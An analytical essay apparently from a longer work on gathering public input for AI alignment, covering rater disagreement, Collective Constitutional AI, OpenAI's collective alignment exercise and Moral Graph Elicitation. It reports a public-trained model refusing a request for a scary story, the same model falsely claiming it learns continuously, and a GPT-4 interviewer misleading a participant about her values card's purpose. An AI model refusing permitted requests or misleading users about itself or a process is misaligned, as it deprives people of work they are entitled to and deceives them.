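Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. The two methods differed by 0.084, more than twice the difference Ali and colleagues found between models trained on women's ratings and models trained on men's (0.035). They conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety.

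The poor result for full agreement is weak evidence for this conclusion. If raters disagreed on 85 percent of the items, requiring agreement would leave only about 260, and a model trained on so few might improve less regardless of what the raters thought. Comparing averaging with the first-rater method is fairer, because both produce one score per item. Averaging reduced toxicity much more, so the additional raters' scores evidently helped. But averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it hides disagreement. The experiment therefore supports counting dissenters' scores more clearly than it supports preserving the whole range of opinion.

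"Every rating" also means every rating left after an earlier filter. Ali and colleagues had already removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving uniform answers, so the result doesn't show that a developer can safely keep careless ratings. Lower toxicity, which was measured by a language model, is also only one sign of better judgment, because a chatbot could become more polite and still repeat the false accident figure.

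Some split votes arise because the developer requires raters to pick a single winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed people in Malaysia three responses to each prompt and let them accept as many as they liked. The study used 20 raters and 107 prompts, with three raters per prompt. For 79 percent of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three raters. For example, one answer might date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when the wider federation was formed. Standard preference data would record one as the winner and the other as the loser. The study shows what a single-winner rule discards, but Chua and colleagues trained no models, so they did not test how keeping that information would change a chatbot.

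The 79 percent figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are stronger evidence, because some participants defended a losing response on coherent cultural or practical grounds. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that vote counts alone can't separate a valid losing response from an invalid one. Letting people accept several responses doesn't solve that problem, because Response B would still count as acceptable if two of three raters believed the false accident figure.

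## Public principles for a chatbot: Collective Constitutional AI

The filters described so far apply to people's judgments of particular responses. A developer can also ask people for general rules and train a chatbot on them through Constitutional AI. In this method, a model applies the rules in place of human raters. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco research group, asked about 1,000 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The two organizations then trained a small research model on the winning rules.

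*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, and Anthropic's earlier blog post of the same name (2023) gives more detail on who decided what. Participants wrote most of the statements and cast the votes, but the organisers set the rules at every step.

| Step | Who decided | Rule | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Both organisations, using the survey company PureSpectrum | US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region | Apparently at least 1,094 people |
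| Screening | Both organisations | Only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI | Number turned away not published |
| Moderation | Collective Intelligence Project alone | No hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, unclear or technically infeasible statements | 275 of 1,127 statements |
| Cleaning | The research team | No "invalid" participants | 1,002 people |
| Selection | The research team | Highest consensus scores, up to 95 distinct ideas | Fewer than half of the 275 statements |
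| Merging and rewording | The research team | Similar statements combined and turned into instructions | 75 principles |

### Who could vote

The screening questions hid their purpose. One asked which of several topics people had discussed with friends or family in the past month, and the other asked what kinds of news they had read in the past four months. Only people who picked generative AI both times could take part. The researchers added this filter because participants in pilots without it had submitted confused and off-topic statements, and attempts to educate participants had not helped.

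Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much less strict test than having read and talked about AI. The sample could match the adult population on age and income and still leave out most people who don't follow technology news. Many of them could have given a sincere and sensible opinion on how a chatbot should treat people, so some exclusions were probably wrongful removals. The filter also did little to screen out uninformed people, because it checked whether they had read about AI, not whether they had understood it.

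The published totals appear to mix data from before and after cleaning. The paper reports 1,002 participants, but its chart of opinion groups shows 708 people in one group and 386 in the other, a total of 1,094. Anthropic explains that the chart uses the raw data, so cleaning apparently removed at least 92 people, or 8 percent. The total of 38,252 votes may also be raw, since it would give 1,002 people an average of 38 votes each, while the reported average of 34 fits about 1,125 people. The average could also be a mistake, because dividing the votes by the 1,127 submitted statements gives 34 too. Anthropic published its cleaning code, but neither the post nor the paper explains what made a participant invalid, so anyone reading only those can't tell whether the team removed bots, careless clickers or people with unusual opinions.

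### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on other people's statements. The researchers changed it so that people had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements using criteria fixed in advance and removed more than three-quarters of them. Nobody has published a breakdown of the removals by reason. Removing a duplicate did participants little harm if an equivalent statement stayed in, and the moderators tried to rewrite unclear statements instead of deleting them. For example, they expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users.

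Other removals prevented a vote on a real question. One participant proposed that the AI should report illegal activity. The moderators classed this as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything, but whether a chatbot should inform on its users is a question of values that people could have voted on. Anthropic also gives the example of a removed statement that would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. Some readers would see this as prejudice and others as caution, and Anthropic concedes that reasonable people can disagree with such decisions.

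The researchers had also written 21 seed statements as examples of suitable rules, because people in the pilots had been confused without them. They adapted seven from Anthropic's own constitution, the 58 principles it was then using to train Claude. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

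Comparing the 21 seeds with the final 75 principles suggests a larger effect. Nine of the seeds are recognisable in the principles, some merged with similar statements from participants, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. The researchers estimated that the public's principles and Anthropic's overlap by about 50 percent. Anthropic's post gives two examples of this overlap, and one of them, on the rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, is a seed that the researchers had adapted from Anthropic's constitution. Participants voted for it and could have rejected it, as they seem to have done with most of the other seeds, but its presence isn't evidence that the public arrived at the idea independently.

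### How the consensus score works

The researchers wanted rules that people with different outlooks could accept, so they did not simply count votes. Polis first places participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together, and then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two. The team scored each statement s by its **group-aware consensus**:

GAC(s) = ∏_g∈G P(agree | g, s)

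G is the set of opinion groups, and P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s. Multiplying these probabilities across the groups gives a score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 if nobody in one group would agree, however popular the statement is in the other.

The scores had no natural cutoff, so the team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the public's highest-scoring statements until they had the same number. They did this partly because they expected training to work best with a constitution of familiar length. The length of Anthropic's own constitution therefore determined how much agreement a public statement needed, and the lowest accepted score was 0.723.

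The table applies this cutoff to some invented votes.

| Votes on the statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support in both groups | 90% | 85% | 0.77 | Yes |
| One group is split | 98% | 55% | 0.54 | No |
| Solid support in both groups | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |
| Near-unanimity in one group, less in the other | 99% | 74% | 0.73 | Yes |
| Many people are unsure, and 2% in each group disagree | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | No |
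| Both groups share a mistake | 95% | 93% | 0.88 | Yes |

The second row shows how the score protects each group. If the groups are the same size, 77 percent of all voters agree with that statement, but it still fails because nearly half of one group doesn't. A statement with equal support in both groups needed 85 percent agreement in each, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates the requirement when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

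However, the protection covers only minorities that Polis detects as a group. If a tenth of voters object to a rule because it would harm people like them, and they are spread evenly over both clusters, the rule scores 0.81 and passes. But a prejudiced group large enough to form its own cluster can block a rule that protects the people it dislikes. The score treats both kinds of dissent alike because it doesn't take voters' reasons into account.

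The product also doesn't require a fixed level of support within each group, although Anthropic's post describes the threshold that way. In the table, a statement with 80 percent support in both groups fails, while one with 74 percent support in group B passes because group A is nearly unanimous.

Whether a statement near the cutoff passed also depended on luck. Even if people cast all 38,252 votes on the 275 surviving statements, each statement received only about 139 on average, roughly 49 of them from the smaller group. With so few votes, a statement that 85 percent of each group would support has a standard error of about 0.05 in its score, so it could easily score 0.67 or 0.77. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cutoff of 0.723, so many statements were probably close enough for luck to matter.

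### Votes without a briefing

Participants were told in the instructions that their votes would help train a chatbot, and they could open a list of frequently asked questions on the website. They voted alone, without a briefing on how chatbots work or arguments for and against each statement. Unlike participants in Meta's Community Forum, they could not discuss the statements with each other. Anthropic calls this online deliberation in its post, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that letting participants deliberate, instead of only submitting statements and voting, could produce a more reflective result.

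Some uninformed votes did little damage. The cutoff depended on statements' rank, so random clicking would have lowered most scores by similar amounts and left the order largely intact. The vote also filtered out some nonsense that the moderators had let through, such as a proposal that AI should be an ordained minister.

Honest uncertainty had more effect. A person who doesn't know enough to judge a statement can choose "pass/unsure", but the formula counts only agreement, so this lowers the statement's score as much as a "disagree" does. Rules that take some knowledge to judge could therefore score lower than rules that take no thought. The researchers did not analyse which statements got the most "unsure" votes.

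Like the agreement checks on raters, the score does not filter out a mistake that most people share. Suppose nearly everyone believes the false accident figure from the bike-lane example and votes for a rule that the chatbot should warn cities about the danger. With 95 percent support in one group and 93 percent in the other, the rule scores 0.88, well above most statements in the real exercise.

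This may have happened in the project itself. One accepted principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it answered that it learned continuously and grew smarter with more data. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution answered, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change. Huang and colleagues cite these answers as a sign that the public model had adopted the principle. If they are right, voters who liked the idea of an AI that learns from its mistakes helped to produce one that misinforms people about itself, though a single answer can't establish that the principle was the cause.

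Other votes seem to have had consequences that people didn't foresee. Participants approved a rule that the AI should not be scary, though probably few of them were thinking of people who want to be frightened. The public model then refused a request for a very scary story. The researchers suggest that showing participants examples of chatbot behaviour would have helped them connect abstract rules with results.

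Many accepted rules are also too vague to be wrong. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes rules to choose the response that has the most good qualities, is more convenient, is most worthwhile or is most acceptable. People can agree on such wording but mean different things by it. Two voters who accept the rule about convenience might disagree about whether the short or the long bike-lane response is more convenient.

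Statements that posed difficult choices tended to be left out of the constitution. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got enough support across the groups, although a statement about encouraging the common good, which mentioned no trade-off, did. Huang and colleagues take the generally low level of conflict as a hopeful sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. They measured conflict as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, equivalent to a vote of 87.5 to 12.5 percent. But people easily agree on rules that don't require them to give anything up, and the constitution doesn't specify what the model should do when two of its principles conflict.

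### Merging, rewording and training

Three researchers independently combined similar statements and resolved disagreements by consensus. They thought it unfair for an idea to count several times merely because some participants had proposed it without seeing the earlier versions. Anthropic admits that keeping the duplicates would in one sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that the team was unsure it had made the right choice. After merging, a rule that almost everybody supported had the same weight as one that barely passed.

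The team then rewrote every rule to begin with words such as "Choose the response that", the form Constitutional AI uses for its principles. They tried to change as little as possible, but the new wording turned a ban into a comparison. A participant who voted that the AI should never give information unless it is very confident wanted it to stay silent when in doubt. Under the reworded principle, the model chooses the less doubtful of two responses, even if both are guesses. Nobody asked the participants to approve the merged and reworded list.

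Anthropic trained one model on the 75 public principles and a second, the standard model, on its own 58. Everything else was the same, including the prompts and the human feedback that taught both models to be helpful. Anthropic now thinks using the same prompts was probably a mistake, because some public principles may have had no relevant prompts and therefore little chance to influence the model. The first versions of both models were annoying and might answer "hey" by apologizing for their earlier harmful responses. The researchers fixed this by reducing the weight of the harmlessness data.

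### Testing the public model

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as people judged it | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness or harmfulness, as people judged it | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The models were about equally capable. The last two rows are Elo scores. To calculate them, the researchers had people chat with two models at once and pick the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A gap of 22 points means people would choose the higher-scoring model about 53 percent of the time.

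The direction of that gap is unclear. The paper's table calls the measure harmfulness, but its text calls it harmlessness and then concludes that people found the standard model slightly more *helpful*. The paper also describes the difference as barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant differences. The safest reading is that the people who tried the models hardly noticed a difference.

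The clearest result was that the public model showed less social bias than the standard model on all nine dimensions of a test called BBQ. The test asks questions about people from different social groups without giving enough information to answer them, and a model shows bias if it answers with a stereotype. The improvement was especially large on disability, which Huang and colleagues suggest may reflect the public's emphasis on accessibility. In its post, Anthropic calls the overall difference clear but small.

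This is some evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but it doesn't show that each of the 75 principles is sound. The experiment compared two whole constitutions, so the improvement could have come from the rule about disabilities, the rules about impartiality or several rules together, and some of the others may be useless or mistaken. To find out what one principle does, the researchers would have to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Most of the principles also have nothing to do with the bias that BBQ measures. A low bias score isn't evidence that a chatbot should avoid frightening people or should imply that it learns from its mistakes.

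The improvement might come from general caution, because a model that answers "I can't tell" more often will show less bias when that is the right answer. Another test, which compared the models' answers to political survey questions with those of US adults, offers weak evidence for this. The public model's answers matched the opinions of every political group less well than the standard model's did, by two to three percentage points. The researchers attribute this to more frequent refusals to give an opinion, which probably resulted from the public's own request for impartiality.

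Nobody directly measured how well the model followed its constitution. When the researchers asked the public model whether it agreed with the principle about giving information only with high confidence, they counted its reply as agreement. But the full reply includes the argument that withholding information because of low confidence could limit transparency, which is closer to an objection. *C3AI* (2025), a later project on writing and testing constitutions, noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

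*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Anyone can read the 75 principles and object to one of them, whereas a rater's ignorant or prejudiced choice is hard to find among thousands of comparisons in a preference dataset.

### OpenAI's 2025 exercise

OpenAI started from examples instead of rules. It reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people in February 2025, and in August it published *Collective alignment* (2025), which compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The August study's roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

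Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal response is a matter of opinion, ranked four responses to each, and gave their reasons. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, so participants could comment only on the questions it selected, but they at least knew what a chatbot's behaviour would look like.

The company then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI cautions that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the document, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than public support for the Model Spec. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

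OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the text and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. Neither method included a step to separate informed preferences from uninformed ones. If most participants had ranked a response highly because they believed a false claim in it, the automated method would have favoured changes to the Model Spec that led the ranker to rank it highly too.

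OpenAI's internal reviewers filtered the proposals afterwards, adopting, deferring or declining each one. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, reproduces one of the adopted changes. The Model Spec already allowed general persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording mainly clarifies this rule. It allows such content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party.

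OpenAI did not adopt two requests that were more consequential. Many participants wanted the models to produce political content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. According to the same summary, OpenAI declined the first because of the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting, and put off the second until it had done more research and product work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news item, gives the same account.

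OpenAI was cautious partly because participants had lacked relevant information. They had judged individual prompts without necessarily considering wider effects, such as what happens when a chatbot writes targeted political messages for millions of people. This resembles Harsanyi's appeal to informed preferences, except that OpenAI decided for itself what the facts implied, and it has its own interest in what its products may do. OpenAI states in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment to keep people in control of how AI behaves. In the 2025 exercise, it could have explained the risks to participants and asked whether they still wanted the changes, but it did not take the final proposals back to them.

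## Asking which values are wiser: the moral graph

Anthropic's participants voted on rules without having to explain themselves, so a slogan counted as much as a considered view. Moral Graph Elicitation asks people for the reasons behind their views. A chatbot interviews each participant and writes a short description of what they care about, and participants then judge which of two descriptions is wiser. Their judgments become links in a network of values, the moral graph. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed the graph as a target for training AI models and tried the method on 500 Americans, with funding from OpenAI. The method is meant to filter slogans and ideology out of people's answers without excluding any participants.

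### Taylor's account of moral learning

The philosopher Charles Taylor described values as a language for evaluating options, in which one choice looks noble and another mundane. Drawing on Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues start by defining values as criteria that people use in making choices and that aren't merely instrumental. Suppose you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a close friend. You check that it is open only as a means to an end. But if you also look for somewhere intimate enough for a real conversation, that criterion counts as a value because it reflects something you cherish.

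Taylor also described how people's values improve. Someone who moves from one value to another may see that the new one corrects an error or omission in the old one, which Taylor called an epistemic gain. The person can recognise this gain by comparing the two values, without a universal moral rule. The philosopher Ruth Chang described more comprehensive values that explain when each of two conflicting values should come first. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that respect for the person you are talking to could settle conflicts between honesty and tact in this way.

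Klingefjord and colleagues combine these ideas. They call value A wiser than value B in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. They object to just counting votes for values because the most popular values reflect what people already think and would leave out what some people have learned since.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, also thinks that people disagree about values less than they seem to. Its report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), points out that the World Values Survey asks people whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, but never asks why. People who answer differently might agree much more about what faith and science each make possible.

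Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social or political arrangement over another. People can pick up such a statement from their peers without ever acting on it. But someone who has lived by a value should be able to describe what they paid attention to when they did, so asking about past choices should help separate the values people live by from the ideological statements they repeat. For the same reason, a rousing speech should have less influence on the results. The researchers claim this only for well-meaning participants, since a dishonest one could make up a story.

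### From an interview to a values card

Each participant picked one of three prompts. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent wants a ten-year-old to stop playing on the computer and do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

GPT-4 interviewed each participant, asking what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a rule or slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protected, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then tried to find out what a person with this value pays attention to when choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues call these criteria **attentional policies**, and keep only those that matter to the person for their own sake.

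GPT-4 summarised the result on a **values card**, which has a title, a short summary and a list of attentional policies. For example, under a card called "Igniting Curiosity", ChatGPT should look for signs of genuine curiosity in the user and for opportunities to guide them toward their passions. Participants could ask for changes, and 97 percent ended up with a card.

The list matters most because people can mean different things by the same word. Three people who value honesty would get different cards if one pays attention to how strong the evidence is, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and the third to whether the words feel true to herself.

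People may describe the same value differently, so the software also removes duplicates. It looks for existing cards with similar policies, and a language model decides whether any of them expresses the same value. One test is whether a person following either card's policies would pay attention to exactly the same things. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card instead of a new one and says how well it fits. In a later check, 95 percent of participants given an existing card felt that it represented them well. The trial produced 85 distinct values.

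### Stories about becoming wiser

The researchers wanted participants to judge whether one value improved on another, not which one they liked, so they had GPT-4 pick pairs of related values and write stories about people who had moved from the first to the second. It first identified what both values were really about and what the second made clearer.

One story describes a move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator sticks to strict routines but often feels exhausted and uninspired. After a chat with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of happy reading, the narrator realises that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow. Participants read the story alongside the two cards and said whether the narrator had become wiser.

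Each participant judged three stories. If most voters agreed that moving from one value to another was a gain in wisdom, the graph got a link, or edge, from the first value to the second. According to the institute's report, it rejected edges if a substantial minority thought they should point the other way, or if the answers were too widely spread. Each edge applies only in a particular context, such as when someone lacks motivation. Some pairs of values, such as fostering a healthy family environment and igniting curiosity, have no edge because participants considered neither wiser than the other.

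Finally, PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, turns the edges into a ranking. A web page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. In a moral graph, a value scores highly if people consider it wiser than other high-scoring values. The score of value v is

S(v) = (1 − d) / N + d · Σ_u→v S(u) / L(u)

where N is the number of values, the sum covers every value u with an edge to v, and L(u) is the number of edges leaving u. The constant d is usually 0.85. A value that no edge leaves divides its contribution equally among all the values.

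### Ranking three values by hand

Suppose 100 people say what a chatbot should consider when a user asks about the bike lane. Their answers produce three cards:

- Sixty people hold "Quick Clarity", which means paying attention to whether the user can take in the answer at a glance.
- Thirty-five hold "Full Picture", which means checking that the answer covers everyone affected.
- Five hold "Sound Evidence", which means noticing which claims someone has verified.

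Twenty people read a story about moving from Quick Clarity to Full Picture, and 17 of them say the move is a gain in wisdom. Fifteen people read a story about moving from Full Picture to Sound Evidence, and ten of them say the same. Both moves are added to the graph as edges.

Let b be the score that every value receives before the edges are counted. It includes a share of Sound Evidence's score, because Sound Evidence has no edge leaving it. Quick Clarity scores b because no edge points to it. Full Picture scores b + 0.85b, or 1.85b, and Sound Evidence scores b + 0.85 × 1.85b, or about 2.57b. The three scores must add up to 1, so b is about 0.18.

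| Value | People who hold it | Score with both edges | Score without the second edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick Clarity | 60 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Full Picture | 35 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Sound Evidence | 5 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Sound Evidence ranks first, although only five people hold it and it received fewer favourable votes than Full Picture. It benefits from the 17 votes for Full Picture, even though those voters may never have seen Sound Evidence. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this with hiring by asking each person for the best candidate they know and following the chain of referrals, rather than asking everybody to vote for a candidate. The chain is reliable only if people who accept both steps would also accept a direct move from Quick Clarity to Sound Evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they assume this and that it needs more study.

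In the last column, three of the ten people who favoured Sound Evidence vote against it instead. That leaves seven of 15 in favour, which is not a majority, so the edge disappears and Full Picture ranks first.

The real graph also had few votes per edge. With 500 people judging three stories each, its 100 edges averaged at most 15 votes. A move that only 40 percent of the population would call a gain in wisdom would still win a majority of 15 voters about one time in five. The rule about substantial minorities would catch some of these errors.

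The algorithm can also promote a value that suits its holders' interests. Suppose the five people are shopkeepers whose card is called "Family Livelihoods", and GPT-4 writes a story about a bakery that closes after the street loses its parking. If the story moves ten of 15 voters, Family Livelihoods ranks first with the same score of 0.47.

### The trial of 500 Americans

The sample represented the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes and then answered a survey. For most questions, Klingefjord and colleagues counted a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 as agreement.

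| Participants who | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had ended up in a fair position | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Said the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

For comparison, the researchers ran two consultations, each with 300 people, on Polis, the voting website used in Collective Constitutional AI. One repeated Anthropic's request for chatbot rules, and the other asked how ChatGPT should answer the abortion question. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question. However, a participant who has just had a personal interview and approved a card written about them is likely to feel better represented than someone who voted on strangers' statements. The comparison measures how people felt about taking part, and neither method's results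 were used to train a model that participants could judge.

The abstract reports that 89 percent of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their value wasn't voted the wisest. But according to the main text, participants judged only whether their own value's position was fair, after seeing it between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. An appendix instead describes the 89 percent as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. That would be much stronger evidence, since people can find a result fair and still think it wrong. But they already knew how others had voted, which may have influenced them.

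### Do the cards describe people accurately?

People often accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate, so a high approval rate doesn't show that the cards captured what participants cared about. The researchers could have tested this by showing some people a card written for someone else and checking whether they approved of it less often. They could also have interviewed people twice to see whether they got the same card both times. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, raises a similar concern about research that asks people for their moral preferences only once.

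Klingefjord and colleagues checked whether people who began with a slogan felt less well represented, and found no correlation. This suggests the interview didn't alienate these participants, but they could have been satisfied with an inaccurate card.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values from one prompt would apply to another. Participants chose which cards would be wise to use for their prompt, picking 38.2 percent of the cards written for that prompt and 38.3 percent of those written for other prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. But the software had selected cards similar to each participant's own, which may explain why participants chose cards from other prompts just as often. The cards might also be general enough to suit almost any question.

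Edelman and colleagues warn that a user's satisfaction may be a sign of subtle manipulation, especially after long conversations with an AI. They direct this warning at methods that record people's values as unstructured text, but it also applies to a survey that follows a chatbot interview.

### What one interview left out

GPT-4 rated one participant's first answer about abortion as the most ideological, and the paper includes her full interview. She wrote that abortion was murder, that life was sacred to God, and that the baby felt pain and had a soul. When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college. She said she would have had an abortion then because she was mostly concerned about herself, but her faith had since matured and she had changed her mind. She said she turned to the Bible when she faced hard decisions.

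GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. The card didn't mention the unborn child. The participant agreed with it as long as the user was a Christian, but she said she could not encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that her card would not guide its interactions with all users. She then accepted the card for "fellow Christians" only, but it still lacked this condition when the interview ended.

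The chatbot's assurance was misleading, because the institute wanted to train one model for people of every outlook and her value went into the shared graph. The card kept her religious commitment and left out her hostility to other faiths, which could be seen as a success. But she had not changed her mind about those faiths, and the chatbot had won her approval by misleading her about the card's purpose.

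Her belief that abortion kills someone also disappeared, although it was the first reason she gave and may have been sincere and carefully considered. If so, this was a wrongful removal. The institute concedes in its report that there isn't always a value beneath a rule, in which case the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. The person may like the resulting card even though it leaves out the judgment they came to give.

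The interview shows that a participant can approve a card that omits her main point, which would count as a success in the survey. One interview can't show how often this happens.

Values cards have an advantage when people are misinformed about facts. Someone who believes the false accident figure in the bike-lane example might get a card about protecting cyclists. The figure would not be on the card, so a chatbot with the correct figure could act on the person's concern for safety. But the interview doesn't correct facts, so the mistake could still have an indirect effect if it made the person give safety more weight than they otherwise would.

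### How the stories may have shaped the votes

According to the institute's report, 71 possible edges had enough votes to consider, and voters disagreed too much about the direction of only two of them. The institute takes this as a sign that values are less divisive than people assume.

The stories are another possible explanation. Each one presents a move as a discovery, and the person in it is usually better off at the end. GPT-4 could just as easily have written about someone who quit every hobby when it became difficult, then learned to persevere through discipline. If voters also called that a gain in wisdom, their votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations, but report no test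 in which different people read stories for opposite moves.

GPT-4 also decided which moves people could vote on. The 85 values allow 7,140 possible moves from one value to another, but participants could judge only those for which GPT-4 had written a story. They could not add moves themselves.

The choice of who voted on which values may also have increased agreement. The software showed participants the stories closest to their own values, so people who had talked about religion probably judged mostly religious values. They may have understood those values better than other people would, but the graph could then show agreement within each camp even though the camps had not judged each other's values. People may also have favoured values that resembled their own. The researchers could test this by comparing how people voted on moves toward and away from their own value, and by checking whether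 members of each party favoured values submitted by their party's supporters.

The institute offers some evidence that people didn't simply divide by party. It found cases in which a Republican and a Democrat supported different values but both judged a third value wiser. It also reports that Republicans and Democrats both endorsed their cards and trusted the process, Republicans more strongly. These results don't measure how often people sided with values from their own camp.

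### Did experience rise to the top?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a moral graph can identify expertise without anyone having to choose the experts. They tested this on the abortion prompt, treating women who had considered an abortion as the experts. A language model found 60 conversations in which participants said they had considered or had an abortion. These conversations produced 20 distinct values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 percent of the conversations, or about 13. As the researchers added more edges to the graph, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking. When they ranked values by direct votes instead, it fell slightly.

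The abstract says that expert values "often" rise to the top, but the paper traces only one. It doesn't report what happened to the other 19, which appeared in most of the 60 conversations. The woman who wrote the most ideological answer would probably count as an expert too, since she had once expected to have an abortion. Her value lost to one about a person's own relationship with faith and conscience. A better test would compare the ranks of all 20 values with the ranks of values from people without such experience. Informed Autonomy may have done well because it was popular with everyone, or because GPT-4 wrote persuasive stories about it.

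### From the graph to a trained model

Klingefjord and colleagues proposed a way to train a model on the graph, but did not train one. Their method would identify the context of each message, look up the top value for that context, and have people or an AI rate how well different responses followed the value's attentional policies. The ratings could then be used to train a model through RLHF. The researchers demonstrated the idea by giving GPT-4 suitable cards while one of them talked with it about a child who didn't want to take his medication.

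A card gives a rater more guidance than a rule such as "be fun", but rating responses against cards would not solve the usual problems of RLHF. If raters reward responses that seem attentive to a user's feelings, a model can learn to seem attentive whether or not its advice is good.

In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to fine-tune an open model and have crowd workers evaluate it, but the project's final report gives no results. In 2024 Klingefjord's group, the Meaning Alignment Institute, released *WiseLLama-8B*, a model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 that marks the parts of its answers that reflect particular values. But it was trained on synthetic conversations, with attentional policies chosen by a language model, so it doesn't test whether the 500 participants' wisdom votes improve a chatbot. The institute published no paper with it.

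In June 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute applied its ideas more widely, proposing AI intermediaries that would negotiate with companies on behalf of large groups of consumers and pay the companies according to how much they helped those consumers flourish. In December, Edelman and colleagues described structured models of value, including the moral graph, as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They listed as open questions whether the method can work with larger and more diverse populations, and whether the values it collects can reliably guide AI systems in ways users would endorse. The institute had warned in 2023 that participants had judged only the process and that satisfaction would probably fall once a moral graph had real consequences.

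## Briefing and mediated discussion: the Meta Community Forum and the Habermas Machine

A developer can also use briefings and discussions to improve judgments before counting them, but then needs a way to tell whether the new judgments are better or merely different.

Suppose a woman prefers the longer bike-lane response, takes part in a discussion and then prefers the shorter one. She may have found out that the accident figure is false (learning). She may have noticed that everyone else in her group preferred the shorter response and not wanted to stand alone (conformity). Or the organisers may have briefed the group with quotations from cyclists and none from shopkeepers (steering). Her final vote looks the same in all three cases. Learning corrects her ignorance, but conformity could just as easily have led her to give up a sound opinion, and steering replaces her view with the organisers'.

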